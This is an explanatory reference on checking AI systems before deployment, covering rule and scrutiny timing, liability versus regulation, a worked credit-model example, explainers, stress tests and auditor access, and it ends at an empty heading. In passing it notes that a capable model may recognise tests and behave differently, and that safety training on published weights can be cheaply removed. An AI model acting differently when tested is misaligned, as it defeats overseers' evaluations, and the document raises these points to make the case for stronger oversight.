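# Inspecting AI development before deployment: the costs and benefits of ex-interim regulatory scrutiny

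## When an AI system can be checked: before training, before release and after release

Ex-interim regulatory scrutiny means checking an AI system against legal rules while its developer is still building it, or after training but before anyone outside the company uses it. Regulators have long worked this way in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft before they carry passengers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before companies may sell them. For AI, the practice is newer and much less settled. It can prevent irreversible harm, but it requires skilled staff, time and access to material that companies would rather keep private, so regulators often choose something less demanding.

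An AI system's life has two main phases, training and deployment. In training, a developer runs a learning procedure that uses data to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A lender might train a model on the repayment records of past borrowers. Deployment means putting the system to use outside its developer, by selling it, releasing it to the public or using it in decisions about people, as when the lender starts approving real applications with it. Internal deployment means using a system within the company, before or without releasing it.

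Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, a chapter on the law and economics of automated decisions, distinguish three stages of regulation: ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training but before deployment) and ex-post (after deployment). The stages differ in how much a rule-maker can know. An ex-ante rule is set before there are any data, so it has to be coarse, such as a ban on using race as an input or a limit to simple types of model. An ex-interim rule can respond to the particular model that was trained. A regulator could run a lending model through a simulated recession and forbid its use if it fails. An ex-post rule judges results, such as a gap in approval rates between groups, and results depend partly on luck. A penalty based on defaults would punish a lender with a sensible model if many borrowers defaulted because the economy turned.

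An algorithm is a mathematical object, so an inspector can run it on test cases at the middle stage, before anyone uses it on an applicant. That stage barely exists when people make the decisions, because no one can write down a loan officer's judgement in full and test it in advance. Gillis and colleagues therefore see ex-interim rules as a distinctive opportunity for regulating algorithms.

The chapter is inconsistent about where the stage begins. The abstract places it "post-training but pre-deployment", while the table of regulatory options places it "during development". Here the term covers both, since an inspector can act before deployment by reading training records halfway through or by testing the finished model a week before release. The end of the stage is also unclear, because developers test in rounds, often with small internal trials, and it can be hard to say when a trial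 has become deployment.

### Rule timing and scrutiny timing

Regulators can enforce a legal rule at a different stage of an AI system's life from the one it governs. Gillis and colleagues therefore separate rule timing, the stage a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone checks whether the developer followed the rule. The table gives an example of each combination, adapted from theirs.

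| Stage the rule governs | Check before training | Check during development or before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | A licensing body confirms that a firm will not use a forbidden input | An assessor verifies the input ban before the firm deploys the model | An investigator looks for the forbidden input after the model has harmed people |
| Ex-interim | Impossible | The firm documents and reports a simplified account of the model's weights | An investigator asks whether badly trained parameters caused unequal outcomes |
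| Ex-post | Impossible | Impossible | A regulator measures the model's real effect on different groups |

Three cells are impossible because nobody can check compliance with a requirement before the activity it governs has taken place. An inspector cannot examine a model before it is trained or measure real outcomes before it is deployed.

Regulators can set rules for development and check compliance later, though, and they often have good reason to wait. In a harm-triggered audit, they inspect how a firm developed a system only after they have seen a bad outcome. US discrimination law works roughly like this. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity prompts the case, but the result depends largely on whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, such as predicting job performance. The court therefore examines the tool's development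 after deployment. Waiting saves money because the regulator pays for a deep inspection only where something has gone wrong. The chapter illustrates the saving with figures for an invented lender.

A legal duty to test a system before release is an ex-interim rule, but it does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will look at the tests, either before or after release.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would involve a regulator at every stage of developing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company planning to train a model with more than some large amount of computation would first need authorisation. To get it, the company would supply a training timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. The regulator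 would monitor training and, during that time, set requirements for release, while the company planned experiments to show that the model met each one. The company would run the experiments after training and could deploy the model only if it passed. According to the proposal, much of this does not exist yet, and the main challenges include producing a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them.

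### The model and the process that made it

An inspector can examine the finished model or the process that produced it. In a chapter by Gillis and colleagues, a firm uses training data to produce a decision rule, which turns a person's features into a decision. An inspector can judge whether that rule is acceptable, or study how the firm gets from data to a rule and so what it would have produced from different data. The chapter concentrates on the rule, because only the rule reaches the public and because training can involve manual steps that are hard to capture. It acknowledges that a regulator may need to study the process when the data do not exist yet or the firm cannot share them.

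That seems a reasonable choice for a lender's model. It is less clearly right for a frontier model, which answers open-ended requests that no set of test questions can cover. How the company trained the model, and what its staff noticed during training, may reveal problems that the tests miss.

Different inspections need different kinds of access. Black-box access lets an inspector only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector examine the model's internal computations or parameters. Process access covers training data, training records, internal documents and staff. An inspector who wants to try a lending model on made-up applicants needs only black-box access. Checking whether the training data represent the people who will apply requires process access, because an inspector can't simply read the data off the finished model. Researchers have tested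 experimentally how much the wider kinds of access add to an audit.

### Why some harm is hard to repair later

The benefit of checking an AI system early depends on how bad it would be to check it late. For many systems, a late check would not be very bad because the harm can be remedied. For example, a regulator can order a lender to change its model and compensate the applicants it wrongly refused. Other harms are harder to remedy afterwards.

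The clearest case is a model whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for government registers of frontier models, points out that a company serving a model from its own computers can cut off access when it discovers a dangerous flaw. Once the weights are published, there is no single point of access to close, and other people may already have copies. They may also remove the developer's safeguards. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a policy research group, says that removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200.

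Even a product that can be recalled may also do serious harm before a regulator retrieves it. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. About a month later, doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* offers the episode as a precedent for AI. The comparison is apt on speed, since an online model reaches users faster than a shipped medicine, but weaker on testing. A laboratory in 1937 could establish that the elixir was poisonous, whereas no comparably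 decisive test exists for a general-purpose model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so a developer may not know what its released model can do.

Compensation may also fall short. Limited liability, a cap on what a court or regulator can make a firm pay, weakens any penalty imposed after harm. Once the possible damage exceeds the cap, further damage costs the firm nothing, so the penalty deters least when the potential harm is greatest. Gillis and colleagues note that a regulator able to impose unlimited penalties could steer a firm based on outcomes alone. If penalties are capped, the regulator may also need to examine how the firm developed the system.

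An AI model can cause harm without being released. McKernon and colleagues mention loss of control during testing and the leak or theft of a model's weights. A company might build a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately for safety research, decide never to release it, and still have it stolen. CFG cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as an example of a leak. Internal deployment raises a similar problem, and *Certified Safe* includes a company using a model internally without approval as an example of the first challenge it lists. An inspection in the last week before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms, so scrutiny has to start during development or when the company decides whether to train the model.

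Some harms will also escape any check made before release. Users give models new tools and further training, which can bring out abilities that the original tests never showed. A sufficiently capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If future systems keep learning after release, their test results will become outdated. For these reasons, CFG calls pre-deployment testing necessary but not sufficient, and wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence for it, because surprises after release are at least as much a reason to keep monitoring systems once they are in use.

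### What early inspection costs

Inspection during development needs people who can read training records and judge test results, and most of them work in industry. It also causes delay. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress later raised this to 180, which would be a long wait in a field where a model can fall behind its rivals within months. Inspection could also expose secrets. A model's design, training methods and data sources are commercially valuable, and McKernon and colleagues add that some training techniques would be hazardous in the hands of people unable to use them safely. Finally, what a regulator learns early may be of little use. McKernon and colleagues call early registration "less reliable" because a company partway through development cannot yet assess the model's capabilities or state how much computation the later rounds of training will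 use. They would also have developers review their entries twice a year, because an entry updated only yearly would be out of date before the next update. Early registration would also mean paperwork for the many models that never reach the public. They recommend requiring registration just before public deployment, although they think governments should eventually gain insight into models during development.

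### Regulation or lawsuits: Shavell's four considerations

A government can forgo inspection and let victims sue after harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to administer. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that regulation works poorly when the regulator knows too little, and that liability works poorly when firms escape suits or cannot pay.

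Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and McKernon and colleagues describe governments as dependent on what developers volunteer. This difference in knowledge favours liability, but less than it would for a product whose maker understood it well. Developers' own knowledge is patchy if dangerous capabilities can surprise them, and regulators know less partly because they lack access, which ex-interim scrutiny would give them.

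The case for regulation is stronger when a firm is "judgment-proof", meaning that its assets would not cover the harm it might cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem acute among companies selling AI legal services, because many are young and thinly funded. The largest AI developers could pay for ordinary accidents, but probably not for harm on the scale that worries Anderljung and colleagues, such as a new biological weapon. Insurance does not solve this by itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a judgment-proof firm has no interest in buying cover for liabilities it would never have to meet, so a government would have to make the insurance compulsory.

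Victims may also be unlikely to sue. Providers of AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, and a victim who gets past the contract must still prove fault and causation in a system whose workings are opaque. That takes technical experts and expensive disclosure of the company's records, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* concludes that the cost often stops people from suing. When a customer causes harm by misusing a frontier model, judges and juries would have to decide how careful the developer should have been, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that this is a good way to govern AI development.

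Liability is much cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, a fire does $100,000 of harm, and it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. If a court checks only after a fire, restaurants will still install sprinklers, because going without them means an expected liability of $4,000 (4% of $100,000), and the average cost of checking falls to $5 per restaurant (1% of $500). Checking every restaurant is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, whereas checking only after fires is worthwhile up to $100,000. This difference matters for AI because inspecting its development is expensive.

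Random inspection would close much of this gap. On the same figures, a 2% chance of a $100,000 penalty is enough to make a $2,000 sprinkler system worth buying, and the average cost of inspection falls to $10. The example also assumes that checks are never wrong and cost the same before and after a fire, although an accident can destroy evidence. Lawsuits are also expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* estimates that only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases reaches the victims. Above all, the restaurant must be able to pay. A restaurant with $10,000 in assets has an expected liability of only $400, so it will not buy the sprinklers.

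Shavell observes that the saving comes from waiting for harm, not from using courts. A regulator that investigates and fines firms only after an accident makes the same saving, which is the economic case for harm-triggered audits. Such audits share the weaknesses of lawsuits, since someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the firm, and the firm has to be able to pay. Shavell proposes using both methods, with regulators enforcing a limited list of precautions in advance and the threat of liability motivating firms to take the many others that would cost too much to inspect. For AI, the strongest candidates for the list are precautions against harm that no later payment could undo, such as tests before a developer publishes a model's weights.

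## A lender's credit model: the costs and benefits in numbers

Gillis and colleagues compare early inspection, late inspection and no inspection by calculating what a regulator would gain from each in the case of a hypothetical lender. The lender trains a model to decide who gets credit. A financial regulator, who worries more about bad loans than the lender does, can respond in five ways. The units are arbitrary, so a real regulator can't use the results to decide how much to spend. The results do show what the comparison depends on, and modest changes to the numbers reverse its outcome.

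### Three lending rules and two states of the economy

The lender can deploy one of three rules. The risky rule gives credit to many borrowers, the conservative rule gives it only to very safe ones, and the imprecise rule adds noise that helps nobody. After deployment, the economy is either financially stable (the high state) or unstable (the low state).

| Lending rule | Lender's profit (high / low) | Regulator's payoff (high / low) | Visible outcome (high / low) |
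|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | bad / bad |

The lender earns most from the risky rule in both states. The regulator also prefers it in the high state, because more people get credit. In the low state, marginal borrowers cannot repay, so the regulator would prefer a conservative rule.

The lender has to choose before it knows the state, but its training data give it a hint, which the chapter calls the training signal. The signal is "likely high" with probability 3/4, and the state is then high with probability 2/3. Otherwise the signal is "certainly low", and the state is always low. The state is therefore high half the time (3/4 × 2/3), and when it is low, the lender is equally likely to have had either signal. A lender that used the risky rule in the low state may have had a "likely high"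 signal and been unlucky, or it may have known that the state would be low. The loans go bad in the same way in both cases, so the regulator cannot tell from the outcome alone which one occurred.

After a good signal, the risky rule is worth 3 to the regulator on average (2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1), and the conservative rule is worth 2. After a bad signal, the risky rule is worth −1 and the conservative rule is still worth 2. The regulator would therefore like the lender to use the risky rule after a good signal and the conservative rule after a bad one. This would give the regulator 2.75 on average (3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2), and no regime in the example can do better.

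### No rule, a ban or a penalty for bad outcomes

If nobody regulates the lender, it always picks the risky rule. It earns 4 on average, and the regulator gets 2, the midpoint of 5 and −1.

The regulator could instead ban the risky rule before training starts. The example assumes that enforcing the ban costs nothing. The lender then always uses the conservative rule, so the regulator again gets 2 and the lender's profit falls to 2.5. The ban prevents bad loans in the low state but also good loans in the high state, and with these payoffs the two effects cancel out for the regulator.

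A milder advance rule would restrict the information the lender may use. Gillis and colleagues modelled the advance rule this way in a 2024 draft of the chapter, forbidding the lender to distinguish between the two signals. This restriction had no effect, because the lender would have chosen the risky rule whatever the signal. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, are sceptical of advance restrictions more generally. In their model of discrimination by private firms, the best policy is to make firms disclose their algorithms and otherwise leave training unrestricted.

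The regulator's third option is to wait for results and punish bad ones. Suppose it cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the outcome is bad, for example by excluding the lender from future business. After a good signal, the risky rule earns the lender 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2, while the conservative rule earns 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative rule, even though the regulator would prefer the risky one. It also chooses the conservative rule after a bad signal, so the penalty has the same effect as the ban, with payoffs of 2 for the regulator and 2.5 for the lender.

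### Inspecting before deployment or after a bad outcome

The two remaining regimes involve an inspection, which lowers the regulator's payoff by c. The inspector looks at the training data and the lender's chosen rule, and can tell from them which signal the lender had.

If the regulator inspects before every deployment, it permits the risky rule after a good signal and requires the conservative rule after a bad one. This produces the ideal pattern of lending and gives the regulator 2.75 − c. Since the regulator gets 2 by doing nothing, inspection is worthwhile only if c is below 0.75.

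In a harm-triggered audit, the regulator inspects only if the lender used the risky rule and the low state followed. It imposes the −6 penalty if the lender had the bad signal and lets the lender keep its profit if it had the good one. A lender with a bad signal knows that the risky rule will lead to a bad outcome, an audit and a profit of −6, so it chooses the conservative rule and a profit of 1. A lender with a good signal can safely use the risky rule because an audit would clear it. The regulator again gets the ideal pattern of lending, but pays for an inspection only when a good signal is misleading, which happens a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3). Its result is 2.75 − c/4, which exceeds 2 as long as c is below 3.

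| Regime | Lender's rule after a good signal | Lender's rule after a bad signal | Regulator's result | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Risky | Risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky rule | Conservative | Conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Penalty for bad outcomes (−6) | Conservative | Conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before deployment | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Harm-triggered audit | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

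The two inspection regimes lead to the same loans and differ only in how often the regulator pays c, so the triggered audit is cheaper for every positive c. The threat of an audit deters the lender completely, so inspecting early prevents no additional harm. If c is 1, inspecting every model before deployment leaves the regulator with 1.75, which is worse than not regulating, while the triggered audit leaves it with 2.5.

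This comparison assumes that noticing a bad outcome costs nothing. The chapter's general formula adds the cost of monitoring outcomes to the cost of the audits that follow. If monitoring costs k, the triggered audit is cheaper only when k is less than three quarters of c. This condition is easy to meet for loan defaults, which a lender records anyway, but it would be harder to meet for harms that are difficult to detect or trace to a particular model.

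Because the threat works, the regulator audits only unlucky lenders, and every audit clears the lender. A regulator with a tight budget might reasonably question paying for these audits. But if it stopped and lenders noticed, they would go back to using the risky rule after bad signals. The chapter deals with this by assuming that the regulator commits to its policy in advance and keeps to it.

Some of the saving comes from inspecting less often. With a penalty of −6, a lender with a bad signal will choose the conservative rule if its chance of being caught otherwise is just above one in eight. At exactly one in eight, it would expect 2 − 8 × 1/8 = 1 from breaking the rule, the same as it would earn from the conservative rule. A regulator that inspected one lender in eight at random before deployment, and imposed the same penalty on any it caught, would pay about c/8, half the cost of auditing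 every bad outcome. Auditing one bad outcome in eight would cost even less, about c/32. Gillis and colleagues mention random audits as an extension but do not work them out.

### When a penalty alone is enough

The −6 penalty fails because it is too harsh. Gillis and colleagues note that a lighter one, which cut the lender's profit to 0 after a bad outcome, would deter the lender from using the risky rule after a bad signal but not after a good one. The payoff table gives the range of penalties that work, where P is the lender's profit after a bad outcome. After a good signal, the risky rule earns 4 + P/3 on average and the conservative rule earns 3, so the lender chooses the risky rule if P is above −3. After a bad signal, the risky rule earns P and the conservative rule earns 1, so the lender chooses the conservative rule if P is below 1. Any penalty that leaves P between −3 and 1 therefore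 gives the regulator the full 2.75 without an inspection.

That is better than either inspection regime at any positive c, so the example's own numbers do not support inspection. The argument for inspection depends on some obstacle to a well-sized penalty, and the base example does not include one.

The regulator may not know how large the penalty should be, because setting it requires a good estimate of the lender's profits under rules the lender never used. The exact size matters much less with a harm-triggered audit, because the audit spares unlucky lenders. Any P below 1 works, including −6 or −600, since a lender with a good signal never expects to pay. This seems to be the best reason for including the audit in the example.

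A second obstacle is risk aversion. Under a penalty with P at 0, the lender does exactly what the regulator wants and still loses its profit a quarter of the time through bad luck, which lowers its average profit from 3.75 to 3.25. The lender in the example cares only about averages, so it still complies, but a more cautious lender might fall back on the conservative rule. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make this point about fines for excess defaults in *Unpacking the Black Box*, a study of how to regulate models too complex for a regulator to understand fully. They expect the best policy to combine checks before deployment with fines afterwards.

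Gillis and colleagues stress the obstacle of limited liability. They remark that it could defeat a penalty if the high state sometimes followed even a bad signal. Suppose this happens 40% of the time and the regulator cannot push the lender's profit below 0. After a bad signal, the risky rule earns the lender 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and the conservative rule earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The lender therefore chooses the risky rule, although the regulator would still prefer the conservative one (2 against 1.4). A harm-triggered audit doesn't help, because it relies on the same capped penalty, but an inspection before deployment does, because the regulator can refuse to allow the risky rule.

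### Three changes to the numbers

The three variations below are this reference's own arithmetic and do not appear in the chapter. Each keeps the lender's payoffs and changes something else.

**(a) Weak penalties.** Suppose the regulator can cut the lender's profit only to 1.5. After a bad signal, the risky rule now earns the lender 1.5 even if it is caught, compared with 1 from being conservative. After a good signal, the risky rule earns 4.5, compared with 3. The lender therefore always picks the risky rule, even with outcome penalties or triggered audits. Paying for the audits would reduce the regulator's result below 2. Inspection before deployment still gives 2.75 − c because it depends on the power to block a model, not on a penalty. It is the best option whenever c is below 0.75.

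**(b) Worse harm.** Suppose that the risky rule gives the regulator −10 in the low state instead of −1. This removes the case for inspection. Even after a good signal, the risky rule is worth 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 10 = 0 to the regulator, which is less than the 2 it gets from the conservative rule, so it would forbid the risky rule whatever an inspector found. Inspection would therefore lead to the same result as a ban, but give the regulator 2 − c instead of 2.

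The switch happens when the low-state payoff reaches −4. Below that, no signal in the example is good enough to justify the risk. If the payoff were 2, the risky rule would never be worse for the regulator, and inspection would again be pointless. The value of inspection peaks halfway between, at −1, the figure in the chapter's table. A ban and no rule are equally good there, so the regulator has most to gain from knowing which signal the lender saw. The break-even cost of 0.75 is therefore the highest value that changing this payoff alone could produce, not a typical one.

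Gillis and colleagues reach a similar view about bans by different reasoning. They say advance restrictions make sense when the interests of firm and regulator conflict severely, when the loss from using simpler models is small, or when the regulator knows little about training. They add that worries about AI as an existential threat often reflect a belief that some combination of these conditions holds.

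**(c) Much worse harm, a much better signal and weak penalties.** Suppose the low-state payoff is −100 and a good signal is right 98% of the time. Penalties can again cut profit only to 1.5. After a good signal, the risky rule is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 to the regulator, so it is worth permitting. Inspection gives 3/4 × 2.9 + 1/4 × 2 − c, or 2.675 − c, and a ban gives 2. If the regulator relies on later penalties, the lender uses the risky rule after bad signals too, and the regulator gets 3/4 × 2.9 − 1/4 × 100, or about −22.8.

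Inspection is best here if c is below 0.675, but only with both of the other changes. The signal has to be right more than about 97.1% of the time, or the ban is best again. The penalties also have to be weak. If the regulator could cut profit to 0, the lender would be careful without inspection and the regulator would get the full 2.675. A more reliable signal makes penalties easier to set, because fewer careful lenders get a bad signal. With a signal that is right 98% of the time, any P between −97 and 1 works, compared with −3 to 1 before. This agrees with the chapter's remark that penalties for outcomes may be enough when training data closely resemble the conditions of deployment.

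Severe harm therefore favours inspection only when later penalties do not deter the firm and the inspection is informative enough to change the regulator's decision. In this model, if a catastrophe is possible and tests are right 90% of the time, the regulator does better to ban the risky rule than to inspect it.

### What the auditor looks for

In the example, an auditor sees at once whether the lender had a good or bad signal. A real auditor would have to reconstruct what the lender could have learned from its data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain how this could work in discrimination cases.

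Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse: the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the "screener", and the screener itself, which scores applicants. Nobody can tell what a screener will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it, change one feature of an applicant and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine the choices people made in setting up the trainer, where Kleinberg and colleagues expect to find discrimination. They show that any disparity the algorithm adds comes from the choice of the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may consider, or the training procedure, including the sample of past cases.

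The choice of outcome can cause a lot of harm by itself. A data-entry firm could measure its workers by how much data they enter or by how many hours they spend at work. Measuring hours may disadvantage women if they have more to do at home. If the firm says it chose hours because it values them, an investigator can check that claim against years of its performance reviews and promotions.

Investigators can test the training procedure by training their own model with the same outcome, inputs and data. If theirs predicts much better than the firm's, the firm was careless or hid something. They can also run the firm's trainer on made-up data for which they know the right answer. Kleinberg and colleagues regard manipulation at this step as fairly easy to detect. Skewed data are harder to deal with, because a second model trained on them will be skewed too. If a manager hired only women who had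 interviewed badly, the records will understate how well women perform, and retraining will reproduce the error. An investigator would have to compare the sample with the firm's wider pool of applicants, or with data from elsewhere.

All of this requires process access and records that still exist. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require firms to store their training data and the other components of their algorithms for later examination. A harm-triggered audit saves the regulator the cost of early inspection, but every firm must keep records from the start, including the many that nobody will ever audit. The example does not include the cost of this record-keeping.

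### Regulating a model through a simplified description

An inspector with full access may still not understand the model. A modern credit model can combine hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully summarise, and the lender may want to keep some details secret. The regulator then has to work from a simplified description.

In the chapter's example, the wrong description makes inspection useless. Suppose the regulator's tool can sort the three lending rules into only two groups. The risky and conservative rules may behave alike for most applicants, so a tool that captures overall behaviour would group them together and set the imprecise rule apart. The regulator would then be unable to separate the risky rule from the conservative one, which is the distinction it needs. A tool that separated the risky rule from the other two would be enough, even though it could not distinguish the conservative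 rule from the imprecise one.

Blattner and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of "explainers", which are simple summaries of a complex model. In their version, the regulator picks a handful of variables and runs a linear regression of the model's predictions on them. This splits each prediction into two parts:

prediction = (weights × chosen variables) + remainder

The regulator dictates the weights, and the lender is free to choose the remainder. Blattner and colleagues compare this with requiring a model so simple that the regulator can understand all of it. They prove that the explainer is better for the regulator whenever the difference between what the lender and the regulator want is easier to capture with a few variables than the regulator's ideal model is. They also prove that the best variables to choose are the ones that capture this difference, whereas most existing tools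 look for the variables that best summarise the whole model.

Home-equity credit, which lets people borrow against their houses, illustrates the distinction. Having such a credit line might be a good sign when the economy is stable and a bad sign in a downturn. A lender would weigh it by its average effect, while a cautious regulator would count it only as a warning. A general-purpose explainer might report how the model uses past defaults, because they account for more of its predictions, and leave out the one variable on which the lender and the regulator disagree.

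Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files, using 518 variables to predict whether a borrower would default within two years, and measured the results on the rest. Their explainers used five variables. In the first test, the regulator wanted to narrow the gap between white and minority applicants, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

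| Constraint on the lender | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple five-variable model | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| General-purpose explainer | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Targeted explainer | About 0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explainer removed almost the whole gap and still predicted better than the simple model. It did so by using variables that help predict whether someone belongs to a minority, such as their average credit card limit, rather than those that best predict default.

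The second test was closer to the lender in the chapter, since the regulator cared about losses in a bad economy. The choice of explainer made little difference. Prediction error in the bad state was 0.1564 with the general-purpose explainer and 0.1555 with the targeted one, compared with 0.1778 for an unconstrained lender. Similar variables predicted default in general and in a downturn. Blattner and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the lender, as well as the regulator, prefers a complex model with an explainer to any simple model. The lender gives the good state 80% of the weight, which makes its average error about 0.131 with the targeted explainer and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choosing.

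These tests also make the regulator look more effective than it should. To set the weights, it first worked out its own ideal credit model from the same data that the lender had. The regulator has less to look at with an explainer but still needs to know as much, and one with the data and skill to build a rival model has already done much of the work of a full inspection. In the bad-economy test, the researchers also assumed that the regulator knew exactly which borrowers would default in a downturn.

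#### Stress tests

A stress test requires less of the regulator. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) propose that a regulator run a lender's pricing model on a hypothetical set of borrowers before the lender uses it, and check whether prices differ too much between groups. The idea comes from the tests that the US Federal Reserve has set for large banks since the financial crisis, in which a bank must show how it would fare if growth and house prices fell by given amounts. Unlike an explainer, which examines how a model treats a few variables, a stress test examines how the model treats particular people. The regulator needs only black-box access to run it.

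They prefer this to asking which variables a model uses, and they ran a simulation to show why. They built artificial borrowers from real mortgage applications in Boston, drew ten samples from the same population, and trained a model on each sample using a method that selects its own variables. The ten models selected noticeably different variables, yet in the three they compared in detail, the predicted risks for each racial group were much alike. A regulator who judged the models by their variables would have drawn different conclusions about lenders that behave in nearly the same way. Banning variables did not work well either, because differences between groups persisted after the researchers removed race, and shrank but did not disappear after they removed the ten variables most correlated with it.

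The result of a stress test depends heavily on the test population. In the simulation, the same model gave similar predictions for different racial groups in the more rural parts of the Boston area but quite different ones in more urban Suffolk County. Gillis and Spiess therefore suggest choosing the test population to suit the purpose and using the same one for every lender. They would also keep it secret, because a lender that knew the test cases could build a model that treats only those cases fairly. This approach also spares lenders from collecting data on race, which many don't have, as long as the regulator's test population includes it. Because the defaults in this simulation were invented, it shows that these problems can arise but not how large they are in practice.

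For the lender in the chapter, the equivalent would be to run its model on borrowers in a simulated recession. That could show a regulator that the lender had chosen the risky rule. It would not show whether the lender's training data had indicated a recession, so the test alone could not distinguish a lender who was unlucky from one who knew of the risk.

### What the example leaves out

Gillis and colleagues acknowledge many of the simplifications. In the model, the regulator and the lender both see the signal and know how often each signal is followed by each state. In variation (c), the regulator therefore knows that a good signal is right 98% of the time rather than 96%, a difference that determines whether it should inspect or ban. A regulator in a new market would have few past cases from which to learn such a figure. The chapter leaves open how regulators learn about the markets they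 oversee and whether competing firms would disclose information selectively.

In this example, an inspection also costs the same whenever it takes place and whichever rule is being checked. In reality, a late audit could be cheaper because the regulator knows what went wrong and where to look, or more expensive if staff have left or records are missing. Some restrictions are also much easier to verify than others.

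The model has one firm, which the regulator deals with once. A regulator with many firms would have to decide how often to audit each, and whether to start with a small firm that is probably breaking the rules or a large one that probably isn't but could do more damage. A regulator that dealt with the same firm repeatedly could respond to a first offence with closer supervision, which might deter a firm that a capped fine does not.

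The example also treats the lender's training data as fixed. Good data are expensive, and a lender that wants to avoid a bad signal could choose not to collect the data that might produce one. Neither inspection regime in the example would catch this, because under both the regulator judges the lender by the signal it had. Gillis and colleagues note that firms and regulators may disagree about which data are worth buying, and that this choice can affect fairness as much as the training does. They also leave out privacy and other ethical concerns, which might lead a regulator to forbid an input even if using it would improve every payoff in the table.

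## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A real auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, which has usually been little, whereas the inspector in the lender example sees everything after paying a fixed cost. When Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and brief documentation.

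Casper and colleagues argued that audits miss too much when the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Such an auditor may find an input that makes the model fail, but can't show that none exists, because there are too many to try. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's computations to search for failures, or train it further to see whether harmful abilities return. Process access, which they call "outside-the-box" access, helps the auditor decide where to look. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

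In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access, and asked when an auditor needs more. Their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who surveyed existing techniques but did not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

### Trading access against queries and computing capacity

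Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access an auditor needs for three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from the information available to the auditor. They trained each probe on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones.

They varied three resources: the probe's access to the model, its data (the number of queries), and its computing capacity (measured by the number of parameters in the probe). A neural network passes an input through a series of hidden layers, each of which produces numbers called activations, before it gives an output. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the layer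 nearest the output. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices.

A level curve joins the combinations of access and queries that give equally good audits. If an auditor can give up some access, add queries and stay on the curve, queries can replace access. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

### Estimating a fairness gap

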